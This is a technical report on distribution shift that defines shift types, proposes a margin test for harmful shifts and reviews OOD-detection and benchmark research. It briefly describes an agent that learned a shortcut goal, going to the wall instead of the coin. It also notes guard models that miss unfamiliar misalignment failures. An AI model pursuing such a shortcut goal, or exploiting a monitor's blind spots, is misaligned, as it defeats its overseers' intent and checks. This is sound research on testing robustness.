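# Mitigated and unmitigated distribution shifts: testing whether a shift causes failure

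## What a distribution shift is, and what makes it mitigated or unmitigated

In machine learning, a distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. Suppose a classifier is trained to detect pedestrians in daytime photographs of roads, and a car maker then runs it at night. The pictures are darker, headlights cause glare, and the colours of clothing disappear. The classifier may miss people it would have detected by day, or it may still work, because the outline of a walking person looks much the same in both kinds of picture. The difference between the pictures isn't enough to tell which will happen, and much of the practical work on distribution shift is finding out whether a shift causes failure.

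Real systems fail in this way. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* lists several cases. In one, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from a single hospital, and the networks did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on unseen X-rays from the first. Pretraining, in which developers first train a model on a very large, general body of data, has reduced the problem without removing it. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), modern language models remain vulnerable to many of the shifts that occur in production, including difficult ones such as very long inputs and conversations with many turns.

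### Kinds of shift

A distribution assigns a probability to every pair of an input X and its correct answer Y. Let P be the training distribution and Q the test distribution. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define the absence of shift as P(X, Y) = Q(X, Y), which means that the same inputs appear equally often and have the same correct answers. Such test data are called in distribution. The usual training method picks the model with the lowest average error on the training examples. With enough examples, that model will also do well on new ones from the same distribution, but this is not guaranteed when Q differs from P.

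Test data are out of distribution (OOD) if they come from a distribution other than P. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) uses the term more narrowly, for outliers that share no semantic content with the training data, such as a character outside a handwriting recogniser's label set. This report uses the broader sense, so night-time photographs are OOD for the daytime classifier even though they show the same roads.

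Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same. In symbols, P(X) ≠ Q(X) but P(Y|X) = Q(Y|X), where P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer given the input. The road at night is one example. In another, from Tamang and colleagues, the training pictures show a dog in front of grass and the test picture shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, but the correct answer is still "dog".

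*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines *label shift* as a change in how often each answer occurs, P(Y), while the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(X|Y), stays the same. If the car maker moves the daytime camera from a shopping street to a motorway, pedestrians become rare but look the same. The correct answer for a clear picture doesn't change, but a blurred upright shape that might be a person or a post is now more likely to be a post, so a classifier tuned on the shopping street will raise too many alarms.

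Under *concept shift*, the correct answer for the same input changes, so P(Y|X) ≠ Q(Y|X). In an example from *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a model trained before 2023 may answer Paris Saint-Germain when a user asks which team Messi plays for, although the answer is now Inter Miami. Tamang and colleagues use "concept" and "semantic" shift more broadly to include new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier for dogs and cats.

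The kind of shift affects what a developer can do about it. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines systems that answer when they are confident enough and otherwise abstain. When queries outside the system's scope made up 30% of traffic, an unadjusted system's precision (the share of its answers that were right) fell to 0.753. This is a label shift, and reweighting the data to the exact new proportions brought precision back to 0.935. A change in the outcomes alone was harder to repair. If P(X) stays the same, the inputs show no sign of the shift, so the developer needs fresh labels. Even with them, the system had to withhold roughly half of its answers under a shift of 5% severity. An OOD detector would miss such a shift, because it scores how unlike the training data an input is without using the input's label.

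The *support* of a distribution is the range of inputs that have some chance of appearing in it. Night photographs are outside the support of the training data if every training photograph was taken in daytime, but inside it if one in a thousand was taken at night. Under covariate shift within the support, a developer can in principle weight each training example by Q(x)/P(x), so that the few night photographs count for more. Outside the support, P(x) is zero, so the ratio is undefined and the model has to extrapolate.

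Extrapolation fails most clearly when the training data fit more than one rule. Plaut describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so the agent had no way to distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the right-hand end. It collected the coin about 95% of the time. When the experimenters placed the coin randomly, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand wall, still jumping gaps and avoiding enemies competently. The coin's position had served as a *shortcut*, a feature that accompanies the right answer in training but may not do so elsewhere.

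### The drop and the margin

Measuring the effect of a shift requires two sets of data and a model. The *reference set* is the known, restricted training data against which the tester defines the shift. The *shifted set* is labelled test data that differ from the reference set in a stated way. The *reference model* is trained for the task on the reference set only. The first two terms resemble those in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024), which contrasts the "reference distribution" used to develop a model with the "shifted distribution" on which it is deployed.

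A loss is a number for how bad an answer is. The simplest version is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Write R_P(f) for the average loss of model f on distribution P. With the simple version this is the error rate. If f_P is the model trained on P, the drop in performance under the shift to Q is

D = R_Q(f_P) − R_P(f_P)

Both terms use the same model and differ only in the test data. The second term requires examples from P that were not used in training, since a model usually does better on examples it has already seen. The X-ray comparison has this form, with held-back X-rays from the first hospital representing P and X-rays from other hospitals representing Q. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* defines the same quantity in words and calls it "distributional error".

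D can be zero, or even negative, as when the shifted set happens to contain easier pictures. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues show in *Shift is Good* that when training and test data mix the same components, a model can do better on the test if it was trained on different proportions from those in the test. They compare two ways of training for one test, whereas D compares one model on two tests, but their result is another reason to measure a shift's effect before assuming that it does harm.

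Before running the test, the tester fixes a margin m, the largest rise in loss that is acceptable for the intended use. A shift is *mitigated* if D is no greater than m, and *unmitigated* if D is greater than m and the shift is the cause. Suppose the road classifier is wrong on 4% of daytime pictures and 19% of night-time ones, and the margin is 3 percentage points. D is then 15 points, so the shift to night is unmitigated unless something else explains the gap. The tester has to fix the margin first because someone who already knows D can choose a margin that gives either result.

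The condition about cause matters just as much. Careless labelling of the night pictures would also raise D, and so would a night set with more distant pedestrians, who are hard to see at any hour. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits a drop into three parts: one from a larger share of hard examples of a familiar kind, one from a changed relation between inputs and answers, and one from inputs that were rare or absent in training. The same value of D can come from any mixture of these. Until the tester knows the cause, a shift with D above the margin counts as neither mitigated nor unmitigated. A control model trained in the same way on the same amount of data, but with the shifted kind included, helps identify the cause.

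### What the verdict depends on

Whether a shift is harmful depends on the training set, learner, task and measure of failure as well as the test data, and changing any of these can move D across the margin.

The training set is the clearest case. In an experiment from *MetaShift* (2022), the researchers kept the test images fixed and changed only the training images, making them increasingly distant from the test images on a numerical measure. At a distance of 0.44, a standard classifier for cats and dogs got 84.4% of the test images right. At 0.71 it got 60.5%, at 1.12 it got 35.7%, and at 1.43 it got 24.0%, well below the 50% expected from chance. These are accuracies, not values of D, but any pass mark between 24% and 84% would have given opposite verdicts on the same test set, depending on the training images. In an example Plaut gives from practice, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2021) found that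 face classifiers did poorly on non-Caucasian faces when trained mostly on Caucasian faces, while models of the same architecture did better and more evenly after training on a racially balanced set.

For the road classifier, the developer might add pictures taken at dusk, in heavy rain and in tunnels. Suppose the error at night then falls to 6% and the error on the new, wider reference set is 4%. D is now 2 points and the shift is mitigated, although the training data still contain no pictures taken at night. But D also shrinks if the model's reference set becomes harder, because D subtracts the error on that set. If the night error had stayed at 19% while the reference error rose from 4% to 17%, D would again be 2 points, but the classifier would be no more accurate at night. Anyone comparing training sets should therefore check R_Q as well as D, and may want to set a limit on both.

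The other three parts of the combination (the learner, the task and the measure) can matter as much. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* reports that fine-tuning a pretrained model on the reference data can make it much more robust than a model trained from scratch, but only for some shifts. In *MetaShift*, a classifier for buses and trucks still reached 70.2% at a distance of 1.42, where the one for cats and dogs had collapsed. The choice of measure can reverse a verdict by itself. The reweighted system in *Available Guardrails* recovered its precision but answered only 45.5% of queries, so a tester who counted unanswered queries as failures might well call the same shift unmitigated.

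Dividing cases into in and out of distribution is therefore rather blunt. The LessWrong post *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that this division is too broad and raises the question of how far out of distribution a case lies. D gives a partial answer, since it measures that distance by the damage done to a particular model.

### Where the words and the method come from

"Mitigated" and "unmitigated" are working labels for the two outcomes of the test, not established terms, though the verb "mitigate" is common in the field. Tamang and colleagues use "mitigation" for methods that reduce the effects of a shift, and they assume that a model trained in the standard way will perform poorly on OOD data. The definitions above don't assume this, so performance has to be measured each time. A shift also counts as mitigated if the training data happened to be varied enough or the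 task was easy, even if nobody set out to fix anything.

The method has a clearer origin, in the difficulty of testing large models. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) studied how guard models, which classify a language model's prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, handle failures unlike any in their training data. Off-the-shelf guard models have already been trained on vast safety datasets, so a fair test would require researchers to discover several new types of failure. Developers would probably then train the next generation of models on those failures, and the test would soon be out of date. For their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), Feng and colleagues instead trained their own guard models on a dataset that excluded certain known failures, then tested the models on those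 failures. Researchers can therefore use even an old, well-documented failure as a test, provided that the model's safety training did not include it.

The same problem arises in image recognition. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) examines methods meant to generalise to new kinds of image, and splits their test data into a part that pretraining already covers and a part that it does not. Recent methods excelled on the first part, but every method struggled on the second. A high score on a supposedly unfamiliar test set may therefore be due in good part to earlier exposure, and a tester cannot rule this out without knowing what data the model was trained on.

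Operators of deployed models often have no labels for new data, or get them late, so they watch the inputs for signs of change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that detecting a shift this way does not show how it affects the model, and that testing the effect requires reproducing the shift on a controlled baseline with known labels.

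The tester therefore starts by building the reference set and the shifted sets, then trains the reference model and measures D. If D exceeds the margin, the tester next rules out causes other than the shift, and can then broaden the training data to see which failures disappear. The last step, judging a model already in use, is harder because its developer may not have published the training data. Plaut notes that this is the case for most large language models.

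## Why being out of distribution does not by itself predict failure

A tester can often determine whether new data are out of distribution (OOD) by comparing inputs alone, which is more convenient than measuring D, since that requires running a model on labelled examples. But OOD status cannot substitute for D, because comparing inputs only shows whether two samples differ. It does not show whether the model fails, meaning that its answers are wrong in the places where the data have moved.

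### Shares and errors

Suppose the inputs fall into groups, such as day pictures and night pictures. Write p_g for the share of group g in the training distribution, q_g for its share in the test distribution, and e_g for the model's error rate on that group. The error on the test distribution is each group's share times its error, added up over the groups:

R_Q = Σ q_g e_g

If only the shares change, and the pictures within each group stay the same, then R_P is the same sum with p_g in place of q_g. The drop is

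D = Σ (q_g − p_g) e_g

With only two groups, this simplifies to

D = (q_night − p_night) × (e_night − e_day)

D is therefore the change in the share of night pictures multiplied by the gap between the night error and the day error. A test for shift responds to the change in share but does not measure the gap in errors.

Suppose two versions of the road classifier are both wrong on 4% of day pictures. Classifier A is also wrong on 4% of night pictures, while classifier B is wrong on 30%. Night pictures then rise from 10% of the data to 50%.

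| | Error with 10% night | Error with 50% night | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 4% | 4% | 0 points |
| Classifier B | 6.6% | 17% | 10.4 points |

A test that compares the pictures gets identical data for A and B, so it must return the same result for both. With the margin of 3 points used earlier, the shift is mitigated for A and unmitigated for B. The change in the share of night pictures must have caused B's failure, because nothing else changed.

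Under the same formula, some shifts reduce the error. If the car maker moves classifier B to a fleet that drives only by day, night pictures fall from 10% to zero and the error falls from 6.6% to 4%. A test for shift would flag this change too, given enough pictures.

The calculation assumes that e_g stays fixed, but it may change. New headlamps might cause more glare and make the night pictures harder, and concept shift can raise the error without any change in the inputs. The worst case for the developer is a group that was missing from the training data. If its share rises from zero to, say, 40%, a test for shift will probably detect the change, but D depends on the model's error on that group, which nobody has measured.

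### What tests for shift detect

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) distinguished "malignant" shifts, which damage a model's predictions, from "benign" ones, which barely affect them. They observed that distributions shift constantly in practice, often benignly. Most of their study, however, addressed the easier problem of detecting whether a shift had occurred.

They worked mainly with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered the test sets by adding noise, rotating and enlarging the pictures, removing examples of one class, or making adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to fool a classifier. They then drew between 10 and 10,000 test pictures and ran two-sample tests, which estimate how unlikely the observed difference would be if both samples came from the same distribution. The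 best method ran both samples through a classifier trained on the original data and compared the outputs rather than the raw pictures.

With 20 test pictures, this method detected 54% of the large shifts and none of the small ones. With 10,000, it detected all of the large shifts and 54% of the small ones. Whether it raises an alarm therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the shift. D does not depend on the amount of data, although a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of it. An operator with millions of inputs a day should expect alarms about differences far too small to matter.

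Two of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues detected did no apparent harm. One was in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from many angles. They trained a classifier on angles from 0 to 175 degrees and tested it on angles from 180 to 355 degrees. The shift tests detected a clear difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. When they shuffled the angles at random between the two sets, the tests correctly found no shift.

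The other case was the standard division of MNIST into training and test sets, which is supposed to be random. Many of the most unusual test images were sixes. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A direct comparison of the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference. Anyone who has used the standard division has tested a model under a detectable shift, apparently without any ill effect. The tests also detected a harmful shift, in which the researchers rotated, moved and enlarged MNIST digits by moderate amounts, and accuracy fell further as they altered more of the images.

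To distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, the researchers proposed a further check. They trained a second classifier to tell old pictures from new ones and selected the pictures it most confidently classified as new. They then obtained the correct labels for those pictures and measured the original model's accuracy on them. They called this a heuristic and acknowledged that access to correct labels is a strong assumption. The check can also greatly overstate R_Q when only some of the data have shifted, because it measures the error on the shifted part. For classifier B with half its pictures taken at night, it would give an error near 30%, although the overall error is 17%. Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones remained an open problem, and later work has looked for tests that need no labels.

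Statisticians have also changed the hypothesis they test. A test of equal distributions starts from the assumption that nothing has changed, and with enough data almost any change is evidence against it. The D-SOS test starts from the assumption that the new sample is not materially worse than the old one. This resembles a noninferiority trial in medicine, which checks that a new treatment is not appreciably worse than an established one. The user first chooses a score for how abnormal or troublesome each example is, such as its isolation from the rest of the data, the model's error on it, or the model's uncertainty about it. D-SOS then compares the scores in the two samples, giving the most weight to the highest scores. It raises an alarm only if the new sample has more high scores than chance would explain, so a shift toward fewer abnormal examples does not trigger it.

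In one small example, the iris data, which are measurements of 150 flowers from three species, were split randomly into training and test sets. A test of equal distributions gave a result about as surprising as eight heads in a row from a fair coin, but D-SOS found no sign that the test flowers were worse, whether the score was isolation, error or uncertainty. However, D-SOS comes close to measuring D only when the score is the model's error, which requires labels. With isolation as the score, it still measures how unusual the inputs are, even if it produces fewer false alarms.

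### Shifts that improve performance

The main example from Medvedev and colleagues shows how mismatched proportions can lower the error. A student has N hours to prepare for an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history. Both topics are equally hard, and the error on each is proportional to 1/n after n hours of study. Setting the constant to 1, a student who divides the time 90/10, to match the exam, can expect an error of

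0.9/(0.9N) + 0.1/(0.1N) = 2/N

A student who divides it 75/25 can expect

0.9/(0.75N) + 0.1/(0.25N) = 1.6/N

which is 20% lower. The reason is diminishing returns. After so many hours of European history, moving some of them to Chinese history costs little on the larger topic and gains more on the smaller one.

The 75/25 student also has a negative D. The expected error would be 0.75/(0.75N) + 0.25/(0.25N) = 2/N on a test with the same topic proportions as the studying, but it is 1.6/N on the actual exam. The shift lowers the error, even though the two topics are equally difficult.

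The direction and size of the mismatch still matter. With a 50/50 division, the expected error returns to 2/N, the same as for the student who matched the exam, so the mismatch no longer helps. With a 25/75 division, the expected error is about 3.7/N, nearly twice that student's.

The general result covers mixtures of three or more components that the model learns independently, so that practice on one neither helps nor hurts another. If the error on at least one component varies with the amount of training data, then for almost every test mixture, some different training mixture gives a lower expected error than training on the test mixture itself. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible mixtures. The theorem guarantees that a better training mixture exists, but a developer needs at least a rough idea of the test proportions to make use of this.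 The theorem does not show that a shift the developer did not choose will be harmless.

Medvedev and colleagues also tested the idea on a small language model with about 50 million parameters. The model had to apply between 10 and 50 functions in a row to a single digit. The functions came from a pool of 100,000, some far more common than others. When they replaced 30% of the training data with single-function exercises, drawn evenly from the whole pool, the model was about 2.5 times as sample-efficient. These exercises were also simpler than the test problems, so the changed frequencies may not account for all of the gain.

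Other theoretical work reaches similar conclusions. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) shows that a learner can master some classes of functions when trained on a different distribution but not when trained on the test distribution, even if the designer chooses the best efficient learning method for each training distribution. The paper also accepts that a departure from the training distribution usually degrades performance. In a regression model from *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026), samples from a shifted distribution can be more informative about the target than the same number of samples from the target, if the shifted distribution puts more weight on the fine detail of the function (the "high-frequency" part). If it puts less weight there, the developer needs far more shifted samples than target samples before the shifted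 samples improve the rate of learning. The size of a shift therefore does not by itself determine whether the shift helps.

### OOD detection and failure detection

Everything so far concerns whole samples, but an operator often has to decide about one input at a time, for instance whether to accept a classifier's answer or send the image to a person. Many operators use OOD detectors for this and reject any input whose score is too high. Researchers disagree about whether to judge these detectors by how well they find inputs from another distribution (OOD detection) or by how well they find the model's mistakes (failure detection).

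*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues for failure detection. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs the model gets right, and points out that this differs from the set of in-distribution inputs because a model can be right about some out-of-distribution inputs and wrong about some in-distribution ones.

Suppose the developer trained road classifier B only on day pictures, and 100 of the next 1,000 pictures are taken at night. B makes 36 mistakes on the 900 day pictures and 30 on the 100 night pictures. A perfect OOD detector would reject all the night pictures and no others, however accurate B is on them. Here it would catch 30 of the 66 mistakes and throw away 70 correct answers. If B were as accurate at night as classifier A, the same detector would catch 4 of 40 mistakes and throw away 96 correct answers.

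Guérin and colleagues ran this kind of test on real image classifiers. They paired each of three standard image sets with nine OOD sets, which contained new classes, pictures that the researchers had brightened, blurred or pixelated, or adversarial changes. Using two network architectures, they simulated a perfect detector, one that always correctly identified which set a picture came from. For new classes, the median share of mistakes it caught was below 93%, and all the mistakes it missed were on pictures from the standard sets. The share was even lower for altered pictures and adversarial changes, where the detector also rejected many correct answers. These shares depend on the mix of data. If a stream had fewer pictures of new classes, a larger share of the mistakes would be on pictures from the standard sets, so the detector would miss a larger share.

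The researchers also compared six existing detectors and found that the best at detecting OOD inputs were not always the best at finding mistakes. A developer who chooses a detector by its OOD score may therefore choose the wrong one for finding mistakes.

Deciding where "out of distribution" begins is also a problem. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 pictures by increasing amounts. The classifier's accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at the three higher settings. Nothing in the pictures marks the point at which a brighter photograph becomes OOD. The researchers mention that a set of pictures could be counted as OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold chosen by the user. This is close to the definition of an unmitigated shift, but without the condition about cause. It also makes OOD status depend on the model and the whole set, so it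 cannot classify a single picture.

If OOD status and failure are different, it matters which of them existing detectors respond to. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) investigated this in *ImageNet-OOD*, using networks trained to recognise 1,000 classes of object. They assembled 31,807 photographs of 637 other classes from the same larger collection as the training photographs, and removed ambiguous classes by hand. The new photographs therefore differed mainly in what they showed, so the researchers could compare a change of class with a change of style.

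They tested nine detectors on 13 networks. A common measure of a detector is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen familiar example as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. When the familiar examples were sketches of known classes and the unfamiliar ones were ordinary photographs of new classes, all nine detectors had AUROCs between 26.3% and 46.4%, which means that more often than not they scored the sketch as less familiar than the photograph. In another case, after zooming in on an ostrich, the network still gave the correct answer with 98% confidence. Two of the newer detectors had ranked the original picture as more familiar than over 99% of the new-class photographs, but they ranked the zoomed picture as more familiar than only about 61% of them.

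A strange score for a sketch would still be useful if the network had misclassified the sketch. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the model's mistakes as the target. The simplest method, which uses the probability that the classifier assigns to its top answer, performed best on all five combinations of data. Max-Logit, a newer method that uses the classifier's raw top score before conversion to a probability, was slightly better at finding new classes, with an AUROC of 80.5% against 79.8%, but 2.8 points worse at finding mistakes. The rankings show that Max-Logit gave more familiar scores to misclassified pictures of known classes, rather than stranger scores to the new classes. This improves the result for OOD detection but makes the detector less useful for catching errors.

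*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that such detectors don't properly measure OOD status either. A classifier has a reason to learn only the features that separate its own classes. The researchers trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector based on distances between the network's internal features had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because the network had never needed to tell a dog from a cat. Even a detector trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar data, which a real detector would not have, could not fully separate the two on the harder sets. A better formula for the detector's score therefore won't solve the problem if the features lack the necessary information.

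Detectors based on uncertainty have a different weakness. A classifier can be unsure about an ambiguous picture of a known class and confident about something absent from its training data. If a detector flags the ambiguous picture, Li and colleagues count that as an error, because the picture is in distribution. But the flag might be useful to someone trying to catch mistakes, since the classifier is more likely to be wrong about such a picture. This probably helps explain why the simplest method did so well at failure detection in the ImageNet-OOD experiments. That method would still miss a dog that the network confidently labels as a cat.

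Some detectors score poorly because the benchmark is faulty. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a benchmark whose supposedly OOD examples included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper distinguishes this flaw from Li and colleagues' objection, which also applies to clean benchmarks.

Whether to detect OOD inputs or the model's mistakes depends partly on the purpose. A developer collecting examples of new classes for the next round of training has good reason to look for OOD inputs, regardless of the current model's output on them. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer should look for the model's mistakes.

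### Failures on familiar inputs

A low OOD score does not establish safety either. The CIFAR-10 classifier used by Guérin and colleagues misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, the inputs most familiar to it. In the iris data, one test set contained only flowers from the densest regions of the data. D-SOS raised no alarm when it used isolation scores, but the scores based on error and uncertainty gave reason for concern. Many of these flowers were typical but hard to classify because they lay where two species overlap. When 10% of pictures are taken at night, classifier B makes more than half of its mistakes on daytime pictures.

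A low OOD score suggests that the error rate measured on held-out reference data still applies, provided that the relation between inputs and correct answers has not changed. That error rate may still be too high, and the detector may be unreliable.

### OOD status as a warning sign

Monitoring OOD status is still useful in practice because it requires no labels, so an operator can check every input as it arrives. Inputs from new classes always cause errors, since a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" will be wrong about a frog. Large changes to familiar classes also reduce accuracy a lot, as the brightened pictures show. In the *MetaShift* experiments, accuracy fell steeply as the training images became less similar to the test images.

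There is similar evidence from chemistry. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026) compares several ways of choosing a fixed amount of training data for machine-learned interatomic potentials, which are models that predict how atoms interact. Across three model architectures, choices that under-represented the chemistry of the test set tended to give worse results, and some that moved the training data towards the test set beat random sampling. The paper cautions against treating the mismatch as the only cause. Detectors can also improve an existing safety system. Feng and colleagues found that combining them with guard models caught more failures.

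All of this is consistent with the argument from shares and errors, which shows only that we can't conclude that a model is failing because a shift was detected, or that it is safe because a shift went undetected. OOD status and failure may still often occur together, and in some fields they clearly do. The experiments don't establish how often shifts cause harm in practice, because the researchers chose most of the shifts themselves.

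An alarm raised after 20 pictures also deserves more attention than one that takes 10,000, because only large shifts were detectable from 20 pictures in experiments by Rabanser and colleagues. There is no theoretical limit on the damage an unknown shift can do, so labelling some of the new data is sensible. The same researchers found that they could estimate the model's accuracy on the new data fairly well by labelling between a thousandth and a hundredth of the sample, which is 10 to 100 pictures out of 10,000.

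## Building the reference set and the shifted test sets

The first step is to control the training data, because a model can do well on a supposedly unfamiliar test if it was trained on similar data. Research on CLIP, a widely used image model, shows how misleading a test can be without this control.

### Photographs, renditions and CLIP

CLIP learns to match images with captions, using a very large collection of both from the web. Earlier classifiers, trained mostly on the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, did badly on sketches, paintings and other renditions of the same objects. CLIP did much better, and many researchers concluded that it could generalise to styles outside its training data. But the web is full of sketches and paintings, so CLIP might have done better because it had trained on them.

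Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) investigated this possibility in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. A year earlier, several of them had tested part of it by removing training images that closely resembled the test images and then retraining CLIP. CLIP still did well, so copies of the test images could not explain its scores. However, a training set with no copy of a particular sketch can still contain millions of other sketches. The researchers call the presence of test image copies *sample contamination* and the presence of other images from the same domain *domain contamination*. When they re-examined the training set from the earlier study, they found that at least 6.4% of it still consisted of renditions.

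To remove the renditions, they started with LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and discarded near-duplicates, which left about 200 million. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand. An image counted as natural if it preserved fine texture, as photographs do, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. A third label covered ambiguous images, such as collages. They used 13,000 of the labelled images to train classifiers and applied the best two to the whole deduplicated collection, one to find natural images and the other to find renditions. They set each classifier's threshold so that 98% of the validation images it accepted were classified correctly. These strict thresholds left almost two thirds of the web images in neither group, but they still produced about 57 million natural images, which the researchers named LAION-Natural, and 16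 million renditions.

The researchers then trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural and on other sets of the same size. The table gives each model's accuracy on standard test sets, from which the researchers had also removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training set (57 million images each) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
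| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on random web images, but slightly more accurate on natural images. Both models that had trained on some renditions did better on the rendition tests than on the natural images, so the rendition tests were not simply harder. The researchers repeated the comparison with random web images at dataset sizes from 4 million to 57 million images, and models trained without renditions stayed around 0.4 times as accurate as the comparison models on most rendition tests. They expect the result to hold for larger collections but had too few clean images to check.

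On a further sample of labelled web images, 95% of the images that the natural-image classifier accepted were natural, so LAION-Natural may contain one to three million images that are not clearly natural. If some of them are renditions, 17.8% overstates what CLIP can learn about renditions from natural images alone. The strict filter also removed ambiguous images, which the random set still contained. The second row of the table is therefore a better comparison than the third, since its natural images and renditions all passed the same kind of filter.

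Cleaning the test sets also changed the results. In several of them, at least 5% of the images were of the wrong kind. The model trained only on natural images scored 22.0% on the original rendition tests, about four points higher than on the cleaned ones, because the original tests included photographs, which made its failure on renditions look smaller.

### Tests for models trained on web data

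Most testers cannot retrain a model on tens of millions of images. They can instead look for test data that even a web-scale training set is unlikely to contain.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) does this by inventing new distortions. An older benchmark, ImageNet-C, adds effects such as blur, noise and fog to ImageNet photographs. These were new to a model trained only on clean ImageNet pictures, but blurred and noisy images are common on the web. LAION-C uses six stranger effects. For example, one rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, another covers parts of it with unrelated image patches, and a third brightens and darkens alternate squares in a checkerboard pattern. The paper applies each effect at five strengths to photographs from 16 broad classes, producing more than 130,000 images. The effects don't change the correct answer, so this is a covariate shift.

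The researchers had three kinds of evidence that LAION-C images are OOD for LAION. First, they searched LAION for the ImageNet-C effects and easily found similar images. Second, models did worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, which the researchers took as a sign that LAION-C was less familiar. Third, they measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses a network to compute numbers, called features, from each image and compares their average and spread between two collections. The FID from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

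The distance is the most useful of the three pieces of evidence because it does not depend on whether models fail. The lower scores are weak evidence, since a distortion can be hard without being unfamiliar. Together, the three show at most that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is, so LAION could still contain images with the same kinds of distortion.

An effect that destroys the picture would make any model fail, so Li and colleagues also checked that the task was possible. They took a large model pretrained on LAION images and fine-tuned it on distorted ImageNet pictures. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, and from 88.2% to 97.8% on the checkerboard effect. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 99.8% on undistorted pictures, so it lost about 12 points under the checkerboard effect and 75 under stickers, although the researchers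 had designed both effects to be OOD. In a laboratory experiment with 19 people, the best models matched or beat the best people under most conditions.

In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead looked for OOD examples among ordinary photographs and street scenes to test vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. These models have no fixed list of classes, and developers often keep the training data private, so a tester can't simply choose a class that was missing from training. *OODBench* therefore defines OOD examples by how weakly an object's name is tied to the image, either because the object has little to do with the main scene or because it has an unusual form.

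The researchers found these examples by using two existing models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well an object's name matches an image that contains the object. A model flagged a pair if the score was below 0.05 or if the name of something else scored higher. Pairs that only one model flagged went into a simpler set, and pairs that both flagged went into a harder set. The researchers also checked samples by hand. They then asked ten vision-language models whether each object was in the picture. Guessing would get 50% of the questions right. GPT-4o got 91.95% right on ordinary pairs, 73.37% on the simpler set and 65.13% on the harder one. Most of the other models also lost between 20 and 30 points on the harder set compared with ordinary pairs.

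These drops are real, but unfamiliarity may not have caused them. A small umbrella at the edge of a street scene is hard to spot even for a model trained on many umbrellas. Pairs that received low scores from two models are likely to be difficult for a third, particularly if it uses CLIP to process images, as some of the tested models did. Lin and colleagues tried other scoring models and found that accuracy changed by at most about two points, so the results don't depend on CLIP and BLIP-2 in particular. However, those replacements also select pairs whose image and name match weakly.

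For models with open training data, the researchers estimated how much of this kind of material the training data contained. They report an overlap of at most 5% for 49 out of 50 models, allowing for statistical uncertainty. For closed models, they relied on the drop in accuracy, reasoning that a closed model whose accuracy fell as much as an open model's was probably facing OOD data too. This reasoning is circular in a reference-model test, because a tester who infers the shift from the failure cannot then use the same failure to show that the shift is harmful.

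Every distorted picture in LAION-C has an undistorted original, so the tester knows exactly what changed. OODBench's pictures are much closer to what a camera would record, but the difference between its familiar and unfamiliar sets is harder to state. When the tester controls the training data, as with LAION-Natural, the shifted set can be both realistic and well defined.

### Restricting the training data

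The tester has to decide which kind of data to leave out of the reference set. LAION-Natural restricts the data by style. The MOOD benchmark restricts it by topic: its guard models were trained without certain kinds of known failure. The tester can also restrict data by source, for example to a single hospital. A cut-off date is easy to apply if the records are reliably dated, but many things change from one year to the next, including some of the correct answers, as in the question about Messi's team.

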